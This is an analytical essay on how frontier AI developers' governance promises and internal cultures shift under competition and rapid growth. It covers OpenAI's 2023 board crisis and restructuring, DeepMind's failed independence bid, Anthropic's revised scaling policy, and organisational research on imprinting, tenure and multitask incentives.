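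The directors' legal power was undisputed, but OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, computing power and models. Microsoft supplied the computing power, had access to the technology and was ready to hire the researchers. If the directors had refused to back down, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Even a board willing to destroy OpenAI for the sake of its mission could not have stopped the work, which would have continued at an ordinary company without that mission. Raemon had warned eight months earlier that staff who disagree with a pause can take their knowledge elsewhere.

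Altman later drew a similar conclusion. On a podcast in 2024, he said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure. When Musk's lawyer played the clip in court in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyer had Altman clarify that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is accurate, but the directors appointed their successors under threat of mass resignation, so they weren't exercising much control.

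Another explanation is that the board had enough power but used it badly. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had rushed, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and "did not anticipate" that it would destabilise the company. The board might have kept more support if it had shown staff its evidence and talked to Microsoft beforehand.

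The board would probably still have faced a hard fight. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) describes an interview in which Altman took the employees' letter threatening to resign as proof of their commitment to the mission, because mass resignations "would have torched everyone's equity". But Microsoft had offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him, and employees who wanted to protect their shares had good reason to want him back. Signing carried little risk for them if the threat worked. The letter therefore can't show whether they acted out of commitment to the mission, loyalty to Altman or concern for their own money.

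The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not understand their own organisation. The directors misjudged the staff, and Altman had told the public that the board's power over him was a safeguard. Organisational theorists could have warned them, since Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, had argued in 1938 that an order has authority only if the people who receive it accept it. Altman has since conceded that the structure was something "we maybe should have thought about more than we did", and called it "super important" to think about how to build a resilient organisation.

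The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 is weaker evidence about safety. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if the board tried to stop a dangerous model. Staff might accept a delay to one product more readily than the loss of a popular leader, but they might also resist the delay more if they thought the model was safe and their shares depended on it.

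### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, a year after the crisis, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The company said that large investors wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. The campaign Not For Private Gain objected that the nonprofit in this plan had no explicit connection to AI safety.

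OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. Four months earlier, the company had been planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Altman now assured employees that a nonprofit would remain in control, and added, "That will not change."

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions OpenAI had to accept for approval in October. The nonprofit alone appoints the new corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The corporation must also use the principles in the 2018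 charter, so it is harder to explain why the clause about stepping aside is missing.

These powers are stronger than those of an ordinary company's safety committee, but the 2023 board had strong powers too. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the dismissal of Altman, which looks like an attempt to do so, although its failure supports his argument.

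OpenAI dropped its cap on profits. Altman said the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Under the 2019 plan, the nonprofit would have received all profits above the cap, which OpenAI expected to be by far the larger part if it succeeded. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26% of the shares. That is still a very large endowment, worth about $130 billion when *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the deal. The foundation's holdings had risen to about $167 billion by the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

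The courts have not settled whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer asked in reply which part of its mission the nonprofit now lacked the money to pursue. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

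Another of Altman's expectations is now in doubt. In June 2023 he said that OpenAI would not go public soon, because it might one day have to make "a very strange decision" that stock market investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). Three years later the company filed confidentially for an initial public offering. It said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Altman had already called an offering the most likely path, given how much capital OpenAI needs. If it goes ahead, he will have knowingly accepted the risk he described in 2023.

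### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders worried about Google's ownership from the start. When they sold the company in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. They then spent years seeking a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered legal structures used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Staff drafted ethical rules for the separation, and the founders hired an outside lawyer.

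Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told employees that the effort was over and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained staff and influence inside Google, but the new division was tied even more closely to Google's products.

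The founders had foreseen the problem, devised a remedy and worked on it for years. They failed because Google owned the company, which was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and paid for its research. If they made a mistake, it was selling the company before negotiating the structure, because they had much less to bargain with after the sale. Hassabis and his colleagues may have thought it worth the risk, because without Google's money and computers they might not have had a leading laboratory to protect.

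### Anthropic and the race

Anthropic's founders had firm views about competition when they left OpenAI. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it did not publish some of its research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held back its public release until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

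A year after the essay, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set new industry benchmarks. Several people in AI safety complained that Anthropic's staff had led them to believe the company would stay behind the frontier. The dispute was largely about what was said in private conversations, and the essay contains no such promise. It argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which gives the company a reason to build them.

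Anthropic's pitch to investors makes it hard to believe that the race surprised its leaders. In April 2023, a month after the essay appeared, TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Its leaders seem to have wanted both a slower race and a place at the front of it. Those goals were bound to conflict, and when the leaders had to choose, they chose to be at the front.

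Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was supposed to reconcile the two. It tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, the company would "temporarily pause training" of more powerful ones. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and that governments would eventually turn them into law.

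The first hope came true quickly. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were slower, and no law required every developer to stop at the same point.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and to matching or exceeding its rivals' safety efforts. It also provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

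Anthropic's leaders had considered this possibility at least sixteen months before they changed the rule. A version of the policy from October 2024 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that it publicly admitted the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The pledge mattered most when a pause would be expensive and rivals would not join in, and the revised policy releases Anthropic from it in many of those cases. The leaders may still be right that a pause by one company would achieve little.

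### When changing a plan is good judgement

Adaptability is one of OpenAI's stated principles. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the only way to deal with a very unpredictable future is to update the company's positions as it learns more. He gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full because it feared the effect on society. He says the fear was misplaced but led the company to iterative deployment, in which it releases models in steps and corrects problems as they appear.

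This is a reasonable defence of many of the changes, because a company shouldn't keep following a plan based on a false estimate. In 2015 hardly anyone knew how much computing power the best models would need, and a laboratory that had stuck to its original budget would have had little influence.

The defence is weaker for promises meant to restrain the company later, such as OpenAI's clause on stepping aside and Anthropic's pledge to pause. Both companies expected competition to tempt them, and such promises are useless if they are dropped when that happens. The arrival of competition therefore isn't new information that justifies dropping them. Evidence that the danger was smaller than the companies had thought would be a much better reason.

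Most of the big changes at OpenAI gave it easier access to capital or fewer limits on profit. If its leaders were simply learning, some of their revisions should also have made the company more cautious, even to its own disadvantage. The pattern is what Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift would predict, in which market pressure and legal rules weaken a company's social aims. The clearest exception is the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, which the company made after state officials intervened. Taylor has since written that OpenAI is better for the changes that came out of those talks. If he is right, the company's own judgement in December 2024 was worse than that of the outsiders who pressed it to change.

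Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He did not explain in that document why he left out the promise to stop competing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. If a company explained each change as it made it, outsiders would have a much better chance of telling whether it had learned something or had drifted from its principles.

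### Kept promises and broken ones

The cases here are not a fair sample. Journalists mostly write about promises that companies break, because keeping one usually produces no event to report. Companies that promise little, as some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rivals have done, have little to break, so a simple count of broken promises would make the companies that promise the most look the worst. Nobody has compiled a full list of what AI leaders have said about their own organisations, so there is no way to calculate a failure rate.

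The companies have kept some promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model, in line with its scaling policy, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. About a week earlier, it had slightly narrowed the security standard by excluding some insider threats. Anthropic also kept to its plan for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect most of its board. OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the business, at least formally. The table includes these along with the failures, but a more thorough search would probably find more kept promises, many about routine matters.

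| Expectation | What happened | Reason the company gave | How the outcome looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: research free from any need for financial return | Created a for-profit company in 2019 | Needed far more computing power and capital | Unforeseen |
| OpenAI, 2018: would stop competing with a safe rival close to AGI | Never invoked the clause; left it out of its 2026 principles | None for the omission | Race foreseen; promise apparently set aside |
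| OpenAI, 2018: would publish less research over time | Withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023 | Safety and competition | Correct forecast |
| OpenAI, 2019: no commercial products for now | Released its first product in 2020 | Had to show revenue to raise capital | Unforeseen, but predictable |
| OpenAI, 2019: a cap on investors' profits | Removed the cap in 2025 | Many competitors; investors wanted ordinary shares | Accepted under pressure from investors |
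| OpenAI, 2019: nonprofit control | Planned to end it in 2024; kept it in 2025 | Talks with civic leaders and attorneys general | Kept, largely because of legal pressure |
| Altman, 2023: the board can fire him | The board fired him and took him back within five days | Pressure from employees | Unforeseen by the board and by Altman |
| Altman, 2023: no share sale soon | Filed confidential papers in 2026; no date set | Need for capital | Foreseen and accepted |
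| DeepMind, from about 2015: legal independence within Google | Google ended the talks in 2021 | No detailed public reason | Danger foreseen; outcome forced |
| Anthropic, 2023: did not wish to speed up AI progress | Claimed new industry benchmarks in 2024 | Safety research needs the most capable models | Foreseen and accepted |
| Anthropic, 2023: would pause training without adequate safeguards | Removed the pledge in 2026 | Competition and lack of regulation | Foreseen and accepted |
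| Anthropic, 2023: stricter safeguards for more capable models | Applied them to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 | Precaution | Kept, after a small change to the standard |
| Anthropic, 2023: a trust would come to elect most of the board | The trust now does so | Part of the original plan | Kept |

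## What happens to a company's culture when it grows this fast?

About half of the people who worked at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined since February, when the company dropped its pledge to pause training. Headcount rose from the 2,500 that Dario Amodei gave in February to 5,300, so at least 2,800 people were new. Few of them worked under the pledge, though they can still read it. They also have to learn what the company never wrote down, such as how managers treat someone who asks for a delay, and many of the colleagues they learn it from are almost as new as they are.

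Founders' choices can last for decades, research on how organisations begin suggests, but studies of growth suggest that companies have to give up some of those choices to keep working. The same company can therefore keep some of its founders' choices for decades and have to drop others as it grows.

### What lasts from a company's founding

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay that organisations of a given type tend to appear in bursts and still resemble the period of their founding long afterwards. Farming and building, for example, took shape before the factory age, and in the mid-twentieth century they still relied unusually heavily on family members and the self-employed. Founders use the methods and people available at the time, and the methods survive because they work well enough or because people have come to depend on them. Later researchers called this imprinting,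 after the way a gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees.

Stinchcombe also argued that new organisations are fragile, partly because their members have to learn unfamiliar roles and rely on strangers. A company that doubles its staff every year keeps recreating those conditions.

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), the MIT psychologist Edgar Schein argued that staff learn a founder's assumptions mainly by watching what leaders measure, how they behave in a crisis, what they spend money on, and whom they promote or dismiss. Speeches and statements of values help only if they match what staff see. If a bakery's owner says that quality comes first but asks every Monday only about sales, the bakers will conclude that sales come first. On Schein's account, Amodei's fortnightly talks affect Anthropic's culture less than what happens to the next person there who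 tries to delay a release.

Schein based much of this on companies he advised, especially the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its founder, Ken Olsen, hired bright engineers and let them argue until the best idea won. This worked well while the engineers knew one another and could tell whose estimates to trust. By the time DEC had more than 100,000 employees, the people arguing were often strangers who represented rival groups, each defending its own project. Compaq bought the company in 1998. DEC had also misjudged the personal computer, so it is hard to say how much of its decline came from its culture. But in Schein's account, the founder's culture never disappeared, and people kept arguing as Olsen had taught them to, which produced worse decisions in a much larger company.

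A founder might preserve the company's culture and still get different behaviour from it. This complicates the critics' charge, because they usually imagine the founders' culture fading away.

### Do companies grow through fixed stages?

In a 1972 article for *Harvard Business Review*, the management scholar Larry Greiner argued that growing companies pass through five phases, each ending in a crisis that the managers' previous solution helped cause.

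| Phase | How the company works | Crisis that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Founders and a few staff talk constantly | Leadership: the founders can't manage a larger staff |
| Direction | Professional managers bring in budgets and rules | Autonomy: junior staff know more than their bosses but can't decide |
| Delegation | Heads of units run their own operations | Control: top managers feel they have lost their grip |
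| Coordination | Head office adds reviews and formal planning | Red tape: procedures outgrow their usefulness |
| Collaboration | Teams work across departments with lighter controls | Unknown; Greiner guessed at exhaustion |

The evidence for this scheme is poor, though managers often recognise their own company in it. Greiner relied on case studies. In 2010, Jonathan Levie and Benyamin Lichtenstein reviewed 104 stage models of business growth, found no agreement on the number of stages or on what moves a company from one to the next, and recommended abandoning stage models. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into one of Greiner's phases, since its founders are still in charge but it has six levels of management.

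There is a stronger case for the more modest claim that methods of coordination that suit a small group stop working in a large one. Seven founders form only 21 pairs, so each can know what all the others think, but 5,300 employees form about 14 million. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Growth may not be the only reason. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees who now also have to keep track of large numbers of AI agents.

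### When start-ups changed how they treated their staff

The most useful research for a young technology company is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of Silicon Valley start-ups that began in 1994. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used its data to test whether people leave when a company abandons its founder's organisational blueprint, the early model of how to choose, motivate and supervise staff.

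The researchers recruited 173 companies in fields such as software, computer hardware, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical company was six years old. Of these, 101 supplied usable figures on staff turnover, the share of employees who leave in a year. The figures covered up to four years for each company between 1991 and 1995.

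Interviewers asked each founder whether they had an organisational model in mind when starting the company, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. Two senior researchers then read the transcripts independently and classified each answer by what was supposed to keep people at the company, how it chose them, and how it controlled their work. They usually agreed, and they settled most disagreements with a rule that put unclear answers into a default category. The answers clustered around five of the 36 possible combinations.

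| Blueprint | What keeps staff | How the company chooses them | How it controls work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Belonging, or "love" | Fit with the company's values | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight by the boss | 7% |
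| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the role | Formal procedures | 6% |

The other 30% or so of founders fitted none of the five blueprints. Engineering was the default category, so the study may overstate how common it was.

In earlier work on the same companies, the team found support for imprinting. The founder's blueprint, but not the current chief executive's, predicted how much management and administration a company had years later. That result also makes it less likely that founders were adjusting their accounts of the past to match the present.

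Turnover averaged about 13% a year, and it was higher where the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's. Baron and colleagues counted how many of the three elements had changed and related this number to turnover. They used the square root of turnover because a few companies had very high rates. In their simplest equation, typical turnover is about 7% a year in a company that changed none of the elements and about 21% in one that changed all three. They report this gap as 3.92 percentage points, but it is actually about 14, because they squared the difference between the two square roots instead of subtracting one rate from the other. The effect shrank only a little when they allowed for the company's age, size, industry and funding.

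The researchers had no records of individual departures, so they inferred who had left from how long the remaining staff had been there. For each element of the blueprint that changed, the share of employees with five or more years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher. They concluded that changes of blueprint mainly drive out long-serving staff, though they called this part of the analysis exploratory. Among the 54 companies with complete data, those with higher turnover tended to have slower revenue growth.

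Replacing the chief executive made little difference to turnover unless the blueprint changed too. Changing the blueprint may have done more damage when the first chief executive was still in charge, though this result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers suspected that the founder then serves as a daily reminder of how far the company has moved from its original promises. Altman and Amodei have both stayed on through large changes at their companies, so this would be worth testing on more data.

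Turnover rose most when companies gave up the star or commitment blueprints, and moves toward bureaucracy were also disruptive. Growing companies are under pressure to make these changes. In an article by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007), Michael Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that switching to them from a star or commitment blueprint "proves to be dangerous". He was discussing a later study of the same start-ups, which found that changing the blueprint also made a company more likely to fail. Founders told the researchers that they sometimes switched under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short.

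These results are weak evidence about frontier developers. The median company in the turnover study had about 40 employees. The researchers couldn't date the changes of blueprint, so high turnover may have come first in some companies, although they found no founder or chief executive who described changing the blueprint to reduce turnover. Some of the most interesting comparisons also rest on very few companies. Only one moved from star to bureaucracy, and none from commitment to bureaucracy.

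Anthropic might face that last move, because on outside evidence it looks closest to the commitment blueprint. In Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, Amodei says the company weighs cultural fit as heavily as technical skill and prefers people with small egos who care about the public good. OpenAI seems closer to the engineering or star types. The study classified companies from long interviews, so these classifications are only guesses.

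A bigger difficulty is that none of the three elements of a blueprint concerns the company's purpose. Anthropic could keep hiring people for their values and relying on colleagues to keep one another in line while their idea of acceptable risk slowly changed. It could also become thoroughly bureaucratic and more careful, since formal procedures can ensure that somebody runs the tests. The Stanford research supports the claim that growth disrupts companies in ways their founders may not expect, but it provides no evidence about safety, because the researchers measured departures, revenue and survival.

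The Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* describes a project that found technology founders gave little thought to managing people, and that nearly half left employees to shape the culture. Amodei is unusually attentive by that standard, which helps answer the charge of neglect.

### How quickly newcomers become the majority

A simple calculation shows how fast growth changes who works at a company. Suppose headcount grows at a continuous rate *r* and people leave at a rate *a*, however long they have been there. The company must then hire at a rate of *r* + *a*, to replace those who leave as well as to grow. The people it hired *t* years ago are a small part of today's staff for two reasons: the company was smaller when it hired them, by a factor of e^(−*rt*), and some have since left, which leaves a fraction e^(−*at*). Multiplying the two gives the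 share of today's staff who have been there longer than *t* years:

share with more than *t* years' service = e^(−(*r* + *a*)*t*)

Setting this share to one half gives the median tenure, the length of service that half the staff exceed:

median tenure = ln 2 / (*r* + *a*)

If headcount doubles every year, *r* is about 0.69. With *a* at 0.10, median tenure is 0.69 divided by 0.79, or about ten and a half months, and 55% of the staff have been there for less than a year. Even if nobody ever left, the median would rise only to twelve months. A company that grew by 20% a year and lost people at the same 10% rate would have a median of nearly two and a half years.

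The formula fits the one case where an insider has published suitable numbers. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in that time, and that he was in the top 30% by length of service when he left. If headcount triples in a year and 10% of staff leave, the formula also gives 30%.

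EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported that the investor Paul Kedrosky put Anthropic's median employee tenure at roughly nine months. He inferred this from the company's age and rapid hiring, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The two headcounts suggest he is about right. If more than half of September's staff had joined since mid-February, those employees had been there for nine months at most when Kedrosky published his estimate on 19 November. But Amodei's 2,500 was a round number given in conversation, and if the real figure was nearer 3,000, the median would be somewhat longer.

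Whether diluting a company's culture is bad depends on the culture. If the founders were careless about security, hiring several thousand experienced engineers from banks and cloud companies might improve it. The calculation shows only that a founder can't rely for long on people remembering how things used to be done.

### What people who worked there describe

French-Owen, who had earlier co-founded the software company Segment, said he left OpenAI without any personal quarrel, which makes him a more neutral witness than many former employees. He wrote that "everything breaks" when a company grows that quickly, from its reporting lines to the way it releases products. When he arrived, colleagues told him there was no plan for the next quarter, though the company later introduced one. Teams built the same tools several times over. Decisions came largely from below, and people with good ideas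 could simply start work on them. His team took Codex, a coding product, from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks.

French-Owen also noticed how many engineers had come from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early days. This is the reverse of imprinting, because newcomers bring assumptions from their last employer, and if enough come from the same place, its habits may displace the founders'. He was more reassuring about safety than OpenAI's critics, saying that more people worked on it than outsiders might guess, but mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less on AI that seeks power for itself. The founders had worried a great deal about power-seeking AI. He was describing his own part of the company, though, and stressed that teams differed widely.

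Reports about Anthropic are more worrying. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff had come from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

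Some of that community has turned against the company. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now helps run a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. This hostility is weak evidence that growth changed the culture. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, and they might have objected just as strongly if Anthropic had kept all its original staff and done the same work. The five people who talked about the culture itself are better placed to know, but they are too few to show how common their view is among more than 5,000.

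In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls how the company used to recruit. He held a junior post there from late 2022 to the spring of 2023. He was leaning toward a contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's founders took him aside after lunch for a long talk about how to make AI go well, and he joined. A recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the founders had. Founders can win over a few hundred people this way, and each of them then has some grounds to hold the founders to what they said, but founders can't have long talks with 2,800 people in eight months. Vendrov now calls Anthropic a massive organisation with "many silos and secrets" and says he has little idea what goes on there.

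### More work than people

The most cheerful account comes from an outsider, Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google in their best years. He talked to nearly 40 people at Anthropic over four months. In *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, which he admits consists entirely of hunches, he describes almost all of them as happy. They told him that the company plans no more than 90 days ahead and runs on "vibes", with ideas spreading if enough colleagues like them.

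He thinks a company's good years last while there is more work than people to do it. At Google, he says, those years ended in 2011, when Larry Page became chief executive and cut back the list of projects but kept all the engineers. There was perhaps half as much work to go round, so people began to fight over it, building empires and claiming projects they never meant to finish. A senior engineer at Amazon told him that nobody there fought over projects because everyone was "always slightly oversubscribed".

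In *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling*, rlsutter, who has managed engineering teams, objects that having more work than people also tends to exhaust them. rlsutter recalls a team that produced more in six months than a competitor had in two years, and lost several of its members eight months later. The reply also questions Yegge's sample, because by Yegge's own account Anthropic gently pushes out people who don't behave like happy worker bees, so anyone who talks to those who remain will find them happy. When nobody writes down what counts as good work, people start watching for signs of approval. rlsutter describes an engineer who began testing her ideas in private after her team made all its work visible, because she didn't know what would happen to her if she made a mistake in public.

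Both writers argue from a few workplaces they happened to know, so neither has shown how good periods usually end. Their explanations are also compatible, since a company could wear out its early staff and then hire too many replacements. The objection about the sample is the most damaging, because it undercuts Yegge's observations as well as his inferences.

If Yegge is even partly right, a pause in training would be harder than Raemon suggested, because managers would compete for the remaining projects just when leaders needed them to cooperate.

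### What careful hiring and low turnover can offset

Anthropic's main defence against dilution is to hire people who already share its values. Harrison and Carroll's *Culture and Demography in Organizations* offers a way to think about whether this works. It presents a mathematical model of how culture passes through an organisation, with three parts: hiring, socialisation (how newcomers pick up the culture) and departures. In computer simulations of the model, they found that the flow of people in and out plays a central role.

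A much simpler model gives a feel for the sizes involved. Take a single norm, such as "stop and tell someone if a test result looks wrong". Suppose a share *h* of new employees already follow it when they arrive, and the rest pick it up at a rate *s*. If growth and departures stay steady, the share of staff who don't follow the norm settles at:

(1 − *h*)(*r* + *a*) / (*r* + *a* + *s*)

If a company doubles every year and loses people at a rate of 10%, this is the share who follow it:

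| New employees who arrive with the norm | Others take one year on average to learn it | Others take four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 24% |
| Half | 78% | 62% |
| Four in five | 91% | 85% |

The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how careful hiring can offset a great deal of growth when newcomers already share the norm, such as a general concern about dangerous AI. Hiring can't supply knowledge that exists only inside the company, such as who has the authority to stop a training run and what happened the last time somebody tried, so only faster teaching helps. If newcomers learned this knowledge in three months on average, the figure in the top row would rise to 83%.

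The model probably overestimates how well norms are passed on, because it assumes that people learn equally fast however few of their colleagues know the norm. In a team made up mostly of newcomers, there may be nobody to learn from. But the model also counts everyone equally, which may lead it to underestimate the influence of long-serving staff. They tend to hold senior posts, and Schein would expect others to copy them.

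Careful hiring also gets harder as a company grows. Anthropic could fill its first few hundred jobs largely with people who already worried about AI, but it now needs accountants, data-centre engineers and a large sales force too. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior posts make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement. Experienced hires need less supervision but bring firmer habits from previous jobs.

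Low turnover has less effect on the makeup of the staff as a whole than on the number of people who remember the early days. Baron and colleagues calculated that 57% of an original group would remain after four years if 13% of staff left each year, compared with just under 30% if 26% left each year. A company that grew from 100 people to 1,600 in that time would still have 57 of its original employees at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one. Either way they are under 4% of the staff, but 57 people can sit in on almost twice as many important decisions as 30.

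A company with low staff turnover can still suffer a serious loss if the wrong people leave. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are the ones who reliably object when a test looks rushed. Most managers would be very happy to lose only 5% of their staff in a year, but that 5% could be those same 50 people.

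## How do incentives change what people inside the company do and believe?

The 50 people who reliably object to rushed tests might also stay but object less each year because objecting never benefits them. The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, that organisations often hope for one kind of behaviour while rewarding another, and that people sensibly do whatever is rewarded.

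One of Kerr's examples was an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay claims accurately. It tracked their mistakes by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, so clerks learned to pay out when in doubt. Kerr also compared American soldiers in the Second World War with those in Vietnam. In the Second World War they went home once they had won, which gave them a personal reason to carry out dangerous orders. In Vietnam they went home after a fixed tour, whether or not the war was going well.

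Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for results they can count. A frontier developer can count benchmark scores, sales and launch dates, but not the disasters that careful testers prevent. Kerr relied mostly on examples, so he didn't show how large the effect is or when to expect it.

### Why effort moves to the better-paid task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Suppose a researcher spends *e*₁ hours a week making models more capable and *e*₂ hours making them safer. The company can't observe the hours directly, only two noisy measures of them, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first might be a benchmark score and the second the number of faults the researcher finds. The company pays:

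*w* = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂

Here *α* is a fixed salary, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the rewards for each measure. In the simplest case, how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, *e*₁ + *e*₂, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other.

If the noise averages out to zero and the researcher works *T* hours in all, expected pay is:

*α* + *β*₂*T* + (*β*₁ − *β*₂)*e*₁

Only the last term depends on how the researcher divides the week. If *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂, every hour moved to capability work raises expected pay, so the researcher spends all their hours on it. Suppose the company pays 3 for an hour of capability work and 2 for an hour of safety work. In a 40-hour week, an even split earns 100 on top of salary and capability work alone earns 120, so the researcher does no safety work even though the company rewards it. The result would be the same with rewards of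 3 and 2.99.

When one part of a job is easier to measure and reward than another, effort moves to the measured part. This is called the multitask problem. Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain and colleagues tested this prediction in Chinese factories in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018). When workers on a flat wage could earn a bonus for quantity, they produced much more, and quality fell sharply. Workers already on piece rates produced only slightly more with the bonus, and their quality held up. The problem is therefore real, but its size depends on how people were paid before.

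The rewards in the model can be anything a researcher wants, including promotion, praise or a larger share of the company's computing power, so the model could apply to frontier developers even though they don't pay researchers by the hour. Outsiders know very little about how AI companies distribute these rewards, so nobody can yet say how well the model describes those companies.

### Why weaker rewards may work better

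Safety is hard to measure, which makes it expensive to raise the reward for safety until it matches the reward for other work. A tester may find no faults because the model is sound or because the tests were poor, so pay tied to the results depends partly on luck. If that is a large part of a tester's pay, they will want a higher salary to accept the risk, and the company will pay more for the same work.

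A little algebra shows what follows. Let an hour of well-balanced work be worth *v* to the company, let working *T* hours cost the researcher *cT*²/2, and let *r* measure how much the researcher dislikes risk. The noise in the two measures has variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂². The company has to set both rewards at the same level, *β*, or the researcher will drop one of the tasks. The researcher then works *β*/*c* hours, and the company and the researcher together gain:

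*vT* − *cT*²/2 − *rβ*²(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)/2

Substituting *T* = *β*/*c* and choosing *β* to make this as large as possible gives:

*β* = *v* / (1 + *rc*(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

Suppose *v* is 10 and *rcσ*₁² is 1. If the company can measure safety as accurately as capability, the best reward for each is about 3.3. If the safety measure has eight times the variance, the best reward for each falls to 1, even though the company can measure capability as accurately as before. If it has no usable measure of safety, it should pay a salary and no bonuses.

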